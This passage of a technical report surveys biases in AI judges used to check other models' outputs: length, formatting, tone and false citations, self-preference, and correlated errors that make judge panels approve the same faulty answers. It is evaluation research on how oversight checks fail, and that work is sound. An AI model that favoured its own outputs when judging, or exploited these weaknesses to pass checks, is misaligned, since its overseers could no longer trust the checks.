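The remedies did not reliably reduce the preference for length. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's length preference from −0.04 to +0.26. Combining it with a rubric and an order swap raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's from +0.24 to +0.36. Yet the same combination gave Flash the highest agreement with people of any configuration, 71.0%, at about a tenth of a cent per verdict. A remedy can evidently improve a judge's agreement with people while increasing its preference for long answers, perhaps because people like long answers too, or because a rubric that scores completeness favours them.

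Other recent results also conflict. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and measured a verbosity bias below 0.011 for every one. Its authors think the problem has become much smaller in practice, but caution that they used a single rubric and one fixed measure of length difference. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested judges that also read images, found that some strongly favoured a wordier version of an answer with the same meaning. A developer can check a particular judge for this bias with pairs like the two paracetamol versions, provided that someone confirms that the padded version is longer and adds no information.

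### Markdown

Markdown is a simple way to mark up headings, bold text and lists. Soumik's April preprint reported very strong preferences, from 0.76 to 0.92, for markdown over plain prose with the same content, but its tests always put the markdown answer first. The later version averages the results from both orders, and the range becomes 0.10 to 0.76.

GPT-4o's fall from at least 0.76 to 0.10 is puzzling, because Soumik found almost no position effect on identical answers. Order may matter much more when the two texts look different. GPT-4o may also have changed between runs, since the study used a model name that doesn't specify a fixed version.

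The preference for markdown depends on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time for mathematics and factual questions, but had no net preference in creative writing. GPT-4o preferred prose for creative writing and, slightly, for code. Lists and headings can make a technical answer easier to follow, so some of this preference may be sound judgment.

To check, Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time and agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown 97% of the time, Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. Two readers, one of them the author, are a very small sample, but the gap between them and the Gemini models is too large to dismiss.

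Models format answers differently, so this preference can change a ranking and may lead a judge to favour models that write as it does. The combined remedy reduced the average effect from 0.84 to 0.58 in the April tests, though part of that reduction may come from the ties that the order swap produces. Soumik recommends putting all answers into the same format before judging, or telling the judge to ignore formatting. A short program can easily remove headings and bold text, but tables and code need more care because their layout carries meaning.

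### Citations

Citations are useful to a reader who can open them, but a tool-free judge sees only that an answer names a source, unless someone includes the source in its input. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) examines how citations relate to verdicts in 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions. The human votes came from 102 researchers who could consult the sources. Four open models judged the same pairs without access to the sources, seeing each pair in both orders.

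Like Dubois and colleagues, the researchers used a regression, but theirs separates an answer's length from its unique content, the share of its meaning that the other answer lacks. It also includes the number of citations and their diversity, which is high when they are spread over many sources. The effects below are changes in the chance of winning when the difference between two answers in a given feature grows by one standard deviation.

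More diverse citations raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 points with human judges and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the model judges. More citations in total lowered that chance by 3.5 points with human judges, 2.1 points with Llama 3.3 70B and 12.8 points with Skywork-Critic 70B, but had no clear effect with Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3 30B.

The judges also differed on length. Gemma and Qwen strongly preferred longer answers even after the regression accounted for unique content, while people showed no significant preference. Skywork, the only one of the four trained specifically as a judge, had almost no length preference, which Hou and colleagues suggest may be due to its training. But Skywork was also by far the most sensitive to the number of citations, so a judge with very little of one bias can still have a large bias of another kind. All four models gave unique content much more weight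 than people did, which fits Hu and colleagues' account.

These are associations, and an answer with varied sources may be better in ways the regression did not measure. The researchers directly tested one remedy, adding a sentence to the prompt to counter length bias, but at least 97% of each judge's verdicts stayed the same. In Xu and Hirasawa's experiments, telling judges to ignore the order of score options had similarly little effect.

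For a minimal check, it is better to include the cited passage, as with the paracetamol leaflet. If that is impractical, a developer can remove the citations before judging and check separately that each source exists.

### Tone and false authority

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, list 12 biases and test each by changing one feature of a prompt. For example, a language model rewrites an answer in a frightened tone or adds a citation to an invented book, and the researchers record whether the judge's verdict changes. Their robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same. They also repeat the original prompt unchanged to see how many verdicts vary by chance.

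The table shows the share of verdicts that stayed the same. The tests of padding and tone used 500 pairs of answers to factual and mathematical questions. The test of false citations used 150 pairs from preference datasets, where the two answers are usually closer in quality.

| Judge | Padding added | Tone changed | Factual prompt repeated | False citation added | Preference prompt repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
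| ChatGPT | 90.0% | 80.4% | 99.8% | 66.2% | 90.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% | 65.3% | 99.0% | 84.6% | 85.6% |
| GPT-4o | 97.7% | 69.9% | 99.8% | 78.7% | 92.5% |
| GLM-4 | 88.7% | 67.9% | 97.0% | 79.6% | 88.4% |
| Claude 3.5 | 95.2% | 66.0% | 99.9% | 86.5% | 91.5% |
| Qwen2 72B | 88.4% | 65.1% | 99.4% | 77.9% | 90.4% |

Tone had a much larger effect than padding. Changing it altered about a third of the verdicts for five of the six judges, whose verdicts almost never changed when the same prompt was repeated. The judges generally preferred less emotional answers, so their accuracy fell when emotion was added to the better answer and tended to rise when it was added to the worse one. Fear had the strongest effect and cheerfulness the weakest. An assistant that gives the right paracetamol limit in an anxious tone could therefore lose to one that gives the wrong limit calmly.

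False citations show why the repeated prompt matters. GPT-4 Turbo kept 84.6% of its verdicts after a false citation was added, but it kept only 85.6% when the same prompt was repeated unchanged, so the citation had little measurable effect on it. ChatGPT's share of unchanged verdicts fell from 90.6% with the repeated prompt to 66.2% with the citation. Invented books and quotations swayed the judges more than invented web addresses did. The judges sometimes gave the citation as a reason in their explanations, while the judges in Marioriyad and colleagues' study rarely gave their labels as a reason.

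These models are now old, and the padding test probably understates the effect on closely matched answers. Ye and colleagues found that judges became less robust as padding increased. Some came to prefer the longer answers, while others came to prefer the shorter ones. A correction that assumes every judge favors longer answers could make the second group's judgments worse.

The researchers suggest adding protective instructions to the prompt and asking a model to look for possible biases before the judging starts. When they tested the second idea, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 each identified the authority bias in 84% of cases. But recognising a bias does not remove it from the verdict. The length instruction in Hou and colleagues' study had only a small effect, which is a reason to doubt that a warning would remove the bias. A developer could have another model rewrite every answer in a neutral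 tone first, but this requires an extra call and the rewrite might change the dose.

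## Preference for a model's own writing

A judge that usually picks its own answers may be right to do so. Self-preference is only the part of a judge's preference for its own answers that their quality doesn't explain. Suppose models A and B answer 100 questions about medicines. A gets 90 right, B gets 60 right, and their errors are independent, so on average only A is right on 36 questions and only B on 6. If A then judges those 42 pairs without a mistake, it picks its own answer 86% of the time but shows no self-preference.

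A low rate also doesn't rule out self-preference. B's model could wrongly pick its own answer in 10 of the 36 pairs it should lose, and its own-choice rate would still be only 38%. To measure self-preference, researchers therefore need other evidence of the answers' quality, such as human labels, known correct answers or other models' verdicts on the same answers.

### One answer, eight judges

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compares how models rank their own answers with how other models rank them. Eight models answered 620 questions that US doctors had submitted to the platform OpenEvidence. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without seeing which model had written which. For each answer, the paper subtracts the rank given by the model that wrote it from the average rank given by the other seven. If the others place an answer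 fourth on average and its own model places it second, the difference is +2.

| Model | Rivals beaten in its own ranking | Average rank from itself | Average rank from the others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 |
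| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

The two columns of ranks follow from the published figures. For example, a model that ranks itself above 89.5% of its seven rivals gives itself an average rank of 1 + 7 × 0.105, or about 1.7.

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. Opus 5 chose its own answers most often, but the other judges also ranked them highest. Sol chose its own answers less often, but its self-preference is three times as large as Opus 5's because the other judges ranked Sol's answers in the middle of the field.

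The measure is less reliable for models near the bottom of the ranking. A judge that ranked answers at random would place its own at 4.5 on average. If the other judges placed those answers seventh, the judge would seem to favour itself by 2.5 places. Random error could explain the small differences for the two Qwen judges. It could not explain the difference for Sol, because the other judges placed Sol's answers close to 4.5, and it would have shifted Opus 5's difference in the opposite direction.

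Rubric scores and ranks gave different results. On a five-point scale, Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet it ranked them above nearly all competing answers. A strict judge can give its own answers low scores and other models' answers even lower ones, so ranks seem the safer basis for comparing judges.

Removing the rubric on 100 of the questions left the average difference at 1.26 places. In simulated consultations with patients, the difference was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62. The researchers have no completed physician ratings yet, so Sol may have been right about some of its answers when the other seven judges were wrong.

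### Three explanations

| Explanation | Why a judge would favour its own answer | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Self-recognition | It detects that it wrote the answer | Models that recognise their own text better favour it more |
| Familiarity | It prefers text that it can easily predict | It also favours predictable text by others, and rewriting its answers weakens the effect |
| Shared mistakes | It misses errors that it would make itself | It accepts the same errors from other models, and a correct reference answer weakens the effect |

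The first explanation, that models favour their own writing because they recognise it, comes from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), which studied three models on tasks such as summarising news. The models had some ability to tell their own texts from those of people and other models, and fine-tuning could make them very good at it. The better a model recognised its own text, the more it favoured that text.

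This correlation could also arise because a model that prefers its own writing appears to recognise it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a study by Davidson and colleagues that found no consistent self-recognition. When the models had to pick out their own answer, they picked the one that seemed best.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed familiarity, which they measured by perplexity. Perplexity describes how hard a text is for a particular model to predict. For a text of *N* words,

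perplexity = exp[ −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ ]

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to word *i* after reading the words before it. (Models actually predict fragments of words, but the calculation is the same.) If a model gives three words the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if it had faced four equally likely options each time.

A model writes by choosing words to which it assigns high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity for it. Wataoka and co-authors found that models rated low-perplexity text higher than people did, whether or not the models had written it. On this account, a judge can favour its own answers without identifying who wrote them, because its own text is usually the most familiar to it.

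The third explanation is that a model repeats its factual errors when it judges. A model that learned the wrong paracetamol limit will write "ten tablets" and, as a judge, approve "ten tablets". Krumdick and colleagues found that judges struggle with questions they can't answer themselves, which fits this explanation well. This explanation is the most worrying one for a minimal check, because the check fails on exactly the errors the model makes.

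Pombal, Rei and Martins compared recognition and familiarity directly in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). They measured self-preference as a ratio, where 1 means none, and calculated it separately for groups of outputs with similar perplexity. Among the outputs that were easiest to predict, the ratio was 1.48 on programming tasks but only 1.03 on health questions. Familiarity may therefore explain nearly all the effect on health but only some of it on code. On code, the ratio rose to 1.88 for outputs that the judge identified as its own. This supports self-recognition as an explanation, but the same pattern would appear if the judge identified outputs as its own because it preferred them.

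*Style, Not Self* (2026) points to particular features of the text. Models judged pairs of solutions to short programming problems, with Gemini as the neutral judge. Compared with Gemini, Claude favoured its own solutions over DeepSeek's by 11.8 points. Differences in correctness did not seem to be the cause, because the combined effect for the two models was about the same when both solutions worked or both failed. But Claude's solutions contained documentation, while DeepSeek's were terse. After the researchers put all the code into a uniform style, Claude's preference fell to −1.1 points. Claude had no preference for its own solutions over Gemini's, which also contained documentation, even before this change.

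DeepSeek's verdicts are harder to explain by familiarity alone. It wrote terse code but preferred the other model's solution 62% to 72% of the time in every pairing, so a judge can evidently prefer code unlike its own.

### Correct answers and gold judgments

Two studies from 2025 tried to separate bias from quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, by Chen, Wei and colleagues, used tasks with answers that a program can verify. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, but much of this preference was justified because those answers were right. The preference is harmful when a model chooses its own wrong answer over another model's correct one. In the example at the start of this section, A's model can do this only on the six questions that B alone got right.

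Even cases where the judge's own answer is wrong can make self-preference look stronger than it is, since they are usually hard questions for the judge. Suppose a judge picks its own wrong answer on 45 of 100 such questions, but also picks the wrong answer on 40 when two other models wrote the answers. Then only 5 of the 45 choices are due to authorship. The other 40 occur because the judge is close to guessing.

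In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues applied a baseline of this kind to reproductions of four well-known studies. Across 16 models and nine datasets, the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Half of the results lost their statistical significance, and some bias remained, though much less than originally measured.

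For tasks without a single correct answer, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a judge's scores for its own responses with "gold" judgments. If the judge gives its own answer 8 and the gold score is 7, the bias is +1. Rewriting both answers in one style reduced the bias by a third to a half, according to the summary in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. This is further evidence that style contributes to the bias, though at least half of the bias remained.

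The gold judgments came from GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and the researchers acknowledge that more capable models might have given a better standard. Models may also share preferences that people don't have, which a standard set by models cannot reveal.

Mikhailov and colleagues deal with this by using both human labels and other judges. Suppose people prefer a model's answers in 50% of comparisons, the model itself does so in 65%, and unrelated judges in 60%. The model exceeds the human rate by 15 points and the unrelated judges exceed it by 10, so only the 5-point difference counts as self-preference. In their results, this difference was positive for most combinations of judge and criterion, including some where the judge was only related to the answering model.

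### Equal-quality pairs

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, avoid human labels by comparing only answers of roughly equal quality. Their method has four steps:

1. Twenty models answer 100 questions, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score every answer from 0 to 10.
2. Two answers to a question count as equally good if their average scores differ by at most 0.25 points.
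3. Each of the 20 models judges pairs that contain its own answer and an equally good one. It sees each pair in both orders, and only a choice of its own answer both times counts.
4. The same model judges equally good pairs by third parties. One of the two answers is the "target", and the researchers count how often the judge picks it both times.

The bias is the own-choice rate from step 3 minus the baseline from step 4. The table gives eight of the 20 results. Its last column shows how often each judge recognised the better of two answers whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points.

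| Judge | Own-choice rate | Baseline | Bias | Recognised a much better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.568 | 0.416 | +0.152 | 81% |
| Grok-4-Fast | 0.373 | 0.337 | +0.035 | 85% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.007 | 0.007 | −0.001 | 51% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.007 | 0.108 | −0.102 | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.119 | 0.271 | −0.151 | 84% |
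| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 | 84% |

Eight of the 20 models clearly favoured themselves, nine clearly favoured others, and three did neither. The quality of a model's own answers didn't predict its bias.

The baseline measures less than it seems to. Yang and colleagues argue that subtracting it removes general tastes, such as a liking for long answers. By their definition, however, every third-party pair enters the baseline twice, once with each answer as the target. Whenever the judge picks the same answer in both orders, exactly one of these two entries counts. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever its tastes. (The researchers seem to have used only a sample of these pairs, but random sampling would not change this on average.)

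LongCat's baseline of 0.434 means it was consistent on about 87% of third-party pairs. If it was equally consistent on pairs with its own answers, it chose its own answer on 74% of them, the other answer on about 13%, and contradicted itself on the rest. That is a strong preference, but it might be for a style that LongCat happens to write in.

A judge can appear unbiased because its verdicts depend on the order of the answers. Llama 3.2 3B's baseline implies that it was consistent on only about 1.4% of third-party pairs. It almost never chose the same answer in both orders, so both rates are close to zero, and so is its measured bias. To avoid treating a judge that barely responds to the answers as fair, Yang and his co-authors require it to recognise the much better answer at least 80% of the time. Two of the eight models that favoured themselves, GLM-4.5-Air and Gemma 3 12B, also fail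 that test.

The definition of equal quality is the other weak point. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 and differed by an average of 0.54 points for the same answer, more than twice the gap that counts as equal. When a strong model's answer gets the same score as a weak model's, the strong model's answer may still be better, and that model may be right to prefer it. Claude's result could mean that Claude undervalues its own answers, or that the two scoring models overvalue them.

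Three experts sorted 1,000 answers, chosen to be hard to separate, into groups of equal quality. Their groups agreed with the automatic labels on 79.8% of pairs, which is fairly reassuring. The results for LongCat and Claude also kept the same direction as the permitted gap varied from 0 to 0.75 points.

The researchers then prompted the four models with the largest positive bias to compare relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity before choosing. Bias fell by 31.5% on average, and the judges remained good at recognising much better answers. But LongCat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the average for the other three was at most 19%. The prompt also told the judges to return only a single letter, so their output doesn't show whether they made the five comparisons. Asking for reasoning before the verdict worked less well and sometimes increased the bias slightly.

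### Authorship labels

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences, so that wording could not reveal which model made a selection. Each model did this 30 times, and the same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other criteria. A simple program still identified the right model from its choices for 50.7% of the selections, where guessing would give 10%.

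Without labels, some judges gave their own selections higher raw scores than those of others, and some gave them lower scores. Kimi K2.6 scored its own 1.09 points higher, while Qwen3.6-35B scored its own 0.90 lower. After statistical adjustment for strict judges and good selections, self-preference was +0.18 points with all ten judges and +0.003 without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. On every criterion, each of those two judges gave one of two neighbouring scores at least 81% of the time. A judge whose scores vary so little can seem to favour itself if the other judges rate its selections low.

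Saying that the effect "disappeared" slightly overstates this result. A second analysis kept all ten judges and let the effect differ between them. The average was again +0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to +0.44, and the standard deviation between judges was 0.41. The experiment showed no clear bias common to all the judges, but individual judges could still have a considerable bias for or against themselves.

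In the second experiment, the prompt labelled a selection either as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model, whether or not this was true. The researchers used pairs of selections that each judge had scored almost equally without labels. A selection scored 0.43 points higher when it was labelled as the judge's own than when it was labelled as another model's. Its actual source had no significant effect, as expected given how the pairs were matched.

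Six of the ten judges raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 only the decrease. The effect also appeared in 90 research proposals, all rewritten in one style. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own work raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

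This experiment shows that telling a judge who wrote a text can change its verdict, but not that judges work out who wrote an unlabelled text. The two may even be separate processes. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models have separate internal pathways for recognition that affects how predictable their output is and for recognition that they can report.

Ansari and colleagues found that labels had a different effect. When they labelled the medical answers with the names of the models that wrote them, average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. But the labels were not equivalent. "Your own selection" is unambiguous, while a model may not recognize a recent product name as its own. Names also carry reputations, and those judges ranked eight named rivals together instead of scoring one item. As with other metadata, it is safest to leave authorship out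 of the packet. This is hardest in self-refinement, where a model reviews a draft that the prompt usually presents as its own.

### The dictionary study

Piaget and colleagues report by far the largest self-preference, which reached 73.3 percentage points. They collected definitions from five English dictionaries and four language models, then had the same four models make 8,000 comparisons between definitions without being told where each one came from.

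A rate can exceed an even split by at most 50 points, so the figure must be a difference between two rates. If it is wins minus losses, for example, the model chose its own definition about 87% of the time. A rate that high can occur without bias, as in the example at the start of this section, which produced 86%.

Models may prefer text by any model to text by people, which makes a preference for their own writing harder to identify. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* re-analyses an earlier experiment in which five models described products, research papers and films, then chose between these descriptions and human ones. Each model chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. On products, models chose their own descriptions 78.8% of the time and other models' descriptions 77.5% of the time. Across all three subjects, models chose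 their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than other models' text, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6.

The analyst runs a company with a declared commercial interest in the question, and the models are now old. But the same design would settle how much a model favors its own dictionary definitions because they are its own. If a model chooses its own definitions over a dictionary's 87% of the time, and the other three models choose those same definitions 82% of the time, its self-preference is about 5 points. The other 32 points above an even split would come from better definitions or from a taste that all the models share.

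A shared taste can't be the full explanation, because the four judges agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.357). Some of their disagreement probably comes from their preference for whichever definition came first. The rest may reflect real differences in taste, including self-preference.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they control for different things. The raw rate at which a judge picks its own writing can be very high, because it includes cases where that writing is better, a preference models share for model-written text, and uncertainty. The measured preference shrinks as researchers account for more of these factors.

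Individual judges can also differ greatly from the average. Chae and her co-authors found no clear average effect among judges that varied widely, and Yang's group found models at both extremes. A developer who wants to know whether a particular judge favours itself therefore learns little from an average over ten or twenty judges.

The remaining differences fit an explanation based mainly on style. Self-preference was common where the judges read full prose or ordinary code, weaker after rewriting, and absent on average where there was no prose to judge. On this explanation, a judge favours its own output when it is written in a style the judge prefers, as with Claude and documented code, and favours another model's output when it isn't, as with DeepSeek's terse code. The judge doesn't need to recognise its own writing. This could also account for negative results such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's,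 although nobody has tested that directly. Labels have an additional effect.

Style explains least about the mistakes a judge shares with the model it checks, which matter most for a minimal check. If an answer wrongly says "ten tablets", rewriting it in neutral prose leaves the dose wrong. Giving the judge a reference answer or the leaflet addresses that problem, and a different judge model may also help if it learned the correct limit. That model should come from another developer, because judges can also favour models trained on their outputs or models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines the preference for models from the same family.

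A developer can measure how much this preference weakens the check by using the catch and false-alarm rates from earlier in the report. The judge assesses wrong answers that its own model and another model gave to the same questions, seeing each answer alone and without labels. If it rejects 60% of the other model's wrong answers but only 45% of its own, the catch rate is 15 points lower when the model checks itself. The false-alarm rates need the same comparison on correct answers, since a judge that is simply lenient towards its own style will also reject fewer of its own correct answers.

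## Panels of judges and the errors they share

A developer who doubts one weak judge can ask several and combine their verdicts. This helps to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. If three judges share every mistake, running them costs three times as much as running one and catches nothing more.

### Majority votes and vetoes

Suppose three judges each miss 30% of bad outputs and reject 5% of good ones. Under a majority vote, a bad output gets through when at least two of them miss it. If their errors are independent, so that one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely, the probability of this is

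3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

Under a veto, the panel rejects an output if any judge objects. A bad output gets through only if all three judges miss it, which has a probability of 0.3³, or 2.7%. But a good output also needs all three judges to approve it, which has a probability of only 0.95³, or 85.7%.

| Rule | Bad outputs missed, independent errors | Bad outputs missed, identical errors | Good outputs rejected, independent errors | Good outputs rejected, identical errors |
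|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 30% | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| Majority of three | 21.6% | 30% | 0.7% | 5% |
| Any objection | 2.7% | 30% | 14.3% | 5% |

If 100 of 1,000 outputs are bad and the judges' errors are independent, the majority vote passes about 22 bad outputs and the veto passes about three. But the veto rejects 226 outputs, more than half of them good, while the majority vote rejects 85. A veto therefore suits a check whose rejected outputs go to a person with time to read them.

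A majority vote can also catch fewer bad outputs than a single judge. If each judge catches only 25% of bad outputs, a majority of three independent judges catches 15.6%, because two of them rarely object to the same output.

### Juries of small models

*Replacing Judges with Juries*, a 2024 paper by researchers at the AI company Cohere, was an early test of panels. It compared a panel of three small models from different developers with GPT-4. The table gives each judge's agreement with human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, on three sets of factual questions.

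| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets at between a seventh and an eighth of the price, but it hardly improved on its best member, and Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel on HotpotQA. GPT-4's poor result on Natural Questions was due in large part to the prompt, since telling it not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725. Every judge had a reference answer, so the experiment tested whether small models can compare two texts, not whether they can find errors from memory.

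The panel was also less biased. On one set of questions, each model that served as a judge got its most inflated score from itself, and pooling the votes reduced the effect of this self-preference.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

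Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so models can agree on errors more often than random choice would predict without sharing origins. But the differences between pairs of models suggest that shared origins also contribute. Models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 agreed on over 99% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

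It is worse for a panel when its judges share the same wrong belief than when they hold different wrong beliefs about the same question. If one judge believes the paracetamol limit is ten tablets and another believes it is twelve, the second may reject "ten" for a bad reason, but its veto still stops the wrong answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this kind of similarity with a relative of Cohen's kappa called CAPA:

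CAPA = (*o* − *e*)/(1 − *e*)

Here *o* is the probability that two models choose the same option, averaged over the questions and calculated from the probabilities each model gives to every option. The expected agreement *e* is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If every question has *m* options, and the models give the correct one average probabilities of *q*₁ and *q*₂,

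*e* = *q*₁*q*₂ + (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)/(*m* − 1)

If two unrelated models are each right on 70% of four-option questions and always certain of their choice, they would agree on 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 52% of them. If two such models actually agree on 76%, their CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5.

The researchers then had nine judges, without reference answers, mark written answers by 39 models to 8,707 hard questions. Qwen2.5 72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B, the smaller model from the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and Qwen2.5 7B scored 41%.

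Across the nine judges, the correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, since a good judge resembles good models. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65. The effect of similarity was larger for judges with fewer than 32 billion parameters, which a developer would choose for a check that takes little compute. These are correlations, and Goel and colleagues note that proving causation would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

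Kim and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A study of 130 models found the same pattern, including between models from different developers. Upgrading every judge on a panel may therefore improve each one but make the panel less diverse.

### Nine judges worth two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculates how many independent judges a panel is worth. If *k* judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the number of effective votes is

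*n* = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Nine judges from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had an average correlation of 0.391 on the first test below, which makes them equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. In MNLI and SNLI, judges decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they choose which of two explanations fits a story better.

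| Test | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same label to 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Rewording the prompt barely changed the number of effective votes, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. A panel of only the best judge from each developer had seven judges and 1.93 effective votes.

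The first three tests somewhat exaggerate the problem. Kohli drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of the answers marked as errors may be reasonable readings. Ten human votes on the same items were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, though that is still about twice what the nine models' votes were worth. Finding the best judge also takes labelled data, so it is easier to identify afterwards than beforehand.

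Suppose the errors of the three judges in the example have a correlation of 0.39, separately for misses and for false alarms. Suppose also that some outputs are harder than others for every judge, with difficulty following a beta distribution. The majority vote then misses 27.8% of bad outputs, only slightly fewer than one judge does. The veto misses 11.9% and rejects 9.9% of good outputs.

Juries drawn from a single model family are worse. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for juries of Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for juries of MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.95, even the veto would miss 28% of bad outputs. In Carro and colleagues' debates, too, none of the multi-judge procedures significantly improved model judges' accuracy, even when more judges were added.

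*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports a more favourable result for panels. In ratings of sentiment and toxicity, average bias fell steadily as panels grew to five judges, with the largest drop from adding the second. The two results are compatible because the biases of a strict judge and a lenient one can cancel out in an average score while both judges overlook the same faulty answer.

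### Fourteen lenient judges

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) studied judges that approve too much. Language models wrote comments to help high-school students fix their faulty Python programs (366 in all). Fourteen models then judged whether each comment was valid, given the assignment, the program, a corrected version and the test results. Human experts labelled the 5,973 comments that six of the models had written and found 453 (7.6%) invalid. Most of these gave wrong advice, and the rest referred to code that did not exist.

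Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. The researchers call this agreeableness bias.

The earlier arithmetic suggests that a majority vote works poorly when judges seldom object. Jain and colleagues instead propose a "minority veto", which rejects a comment when at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid.

| Rule | Invalid comments rejected | Valid comments rejected |
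|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 19.2% | not given |
| Four objections out of 14 | 30.9% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 53.5% | 16.2% |
| Any objection | 71–74% | up to 42% |

The last row follows from two other results. All 14 judges missed the same 26% of the invalid comments (a figure caption gives 29%), and only 58% of the valid comments were correctly accepted by all 14. If each judge had independently caught 25% of the invalid comments, fewer than 2% would have been missed by all 14.

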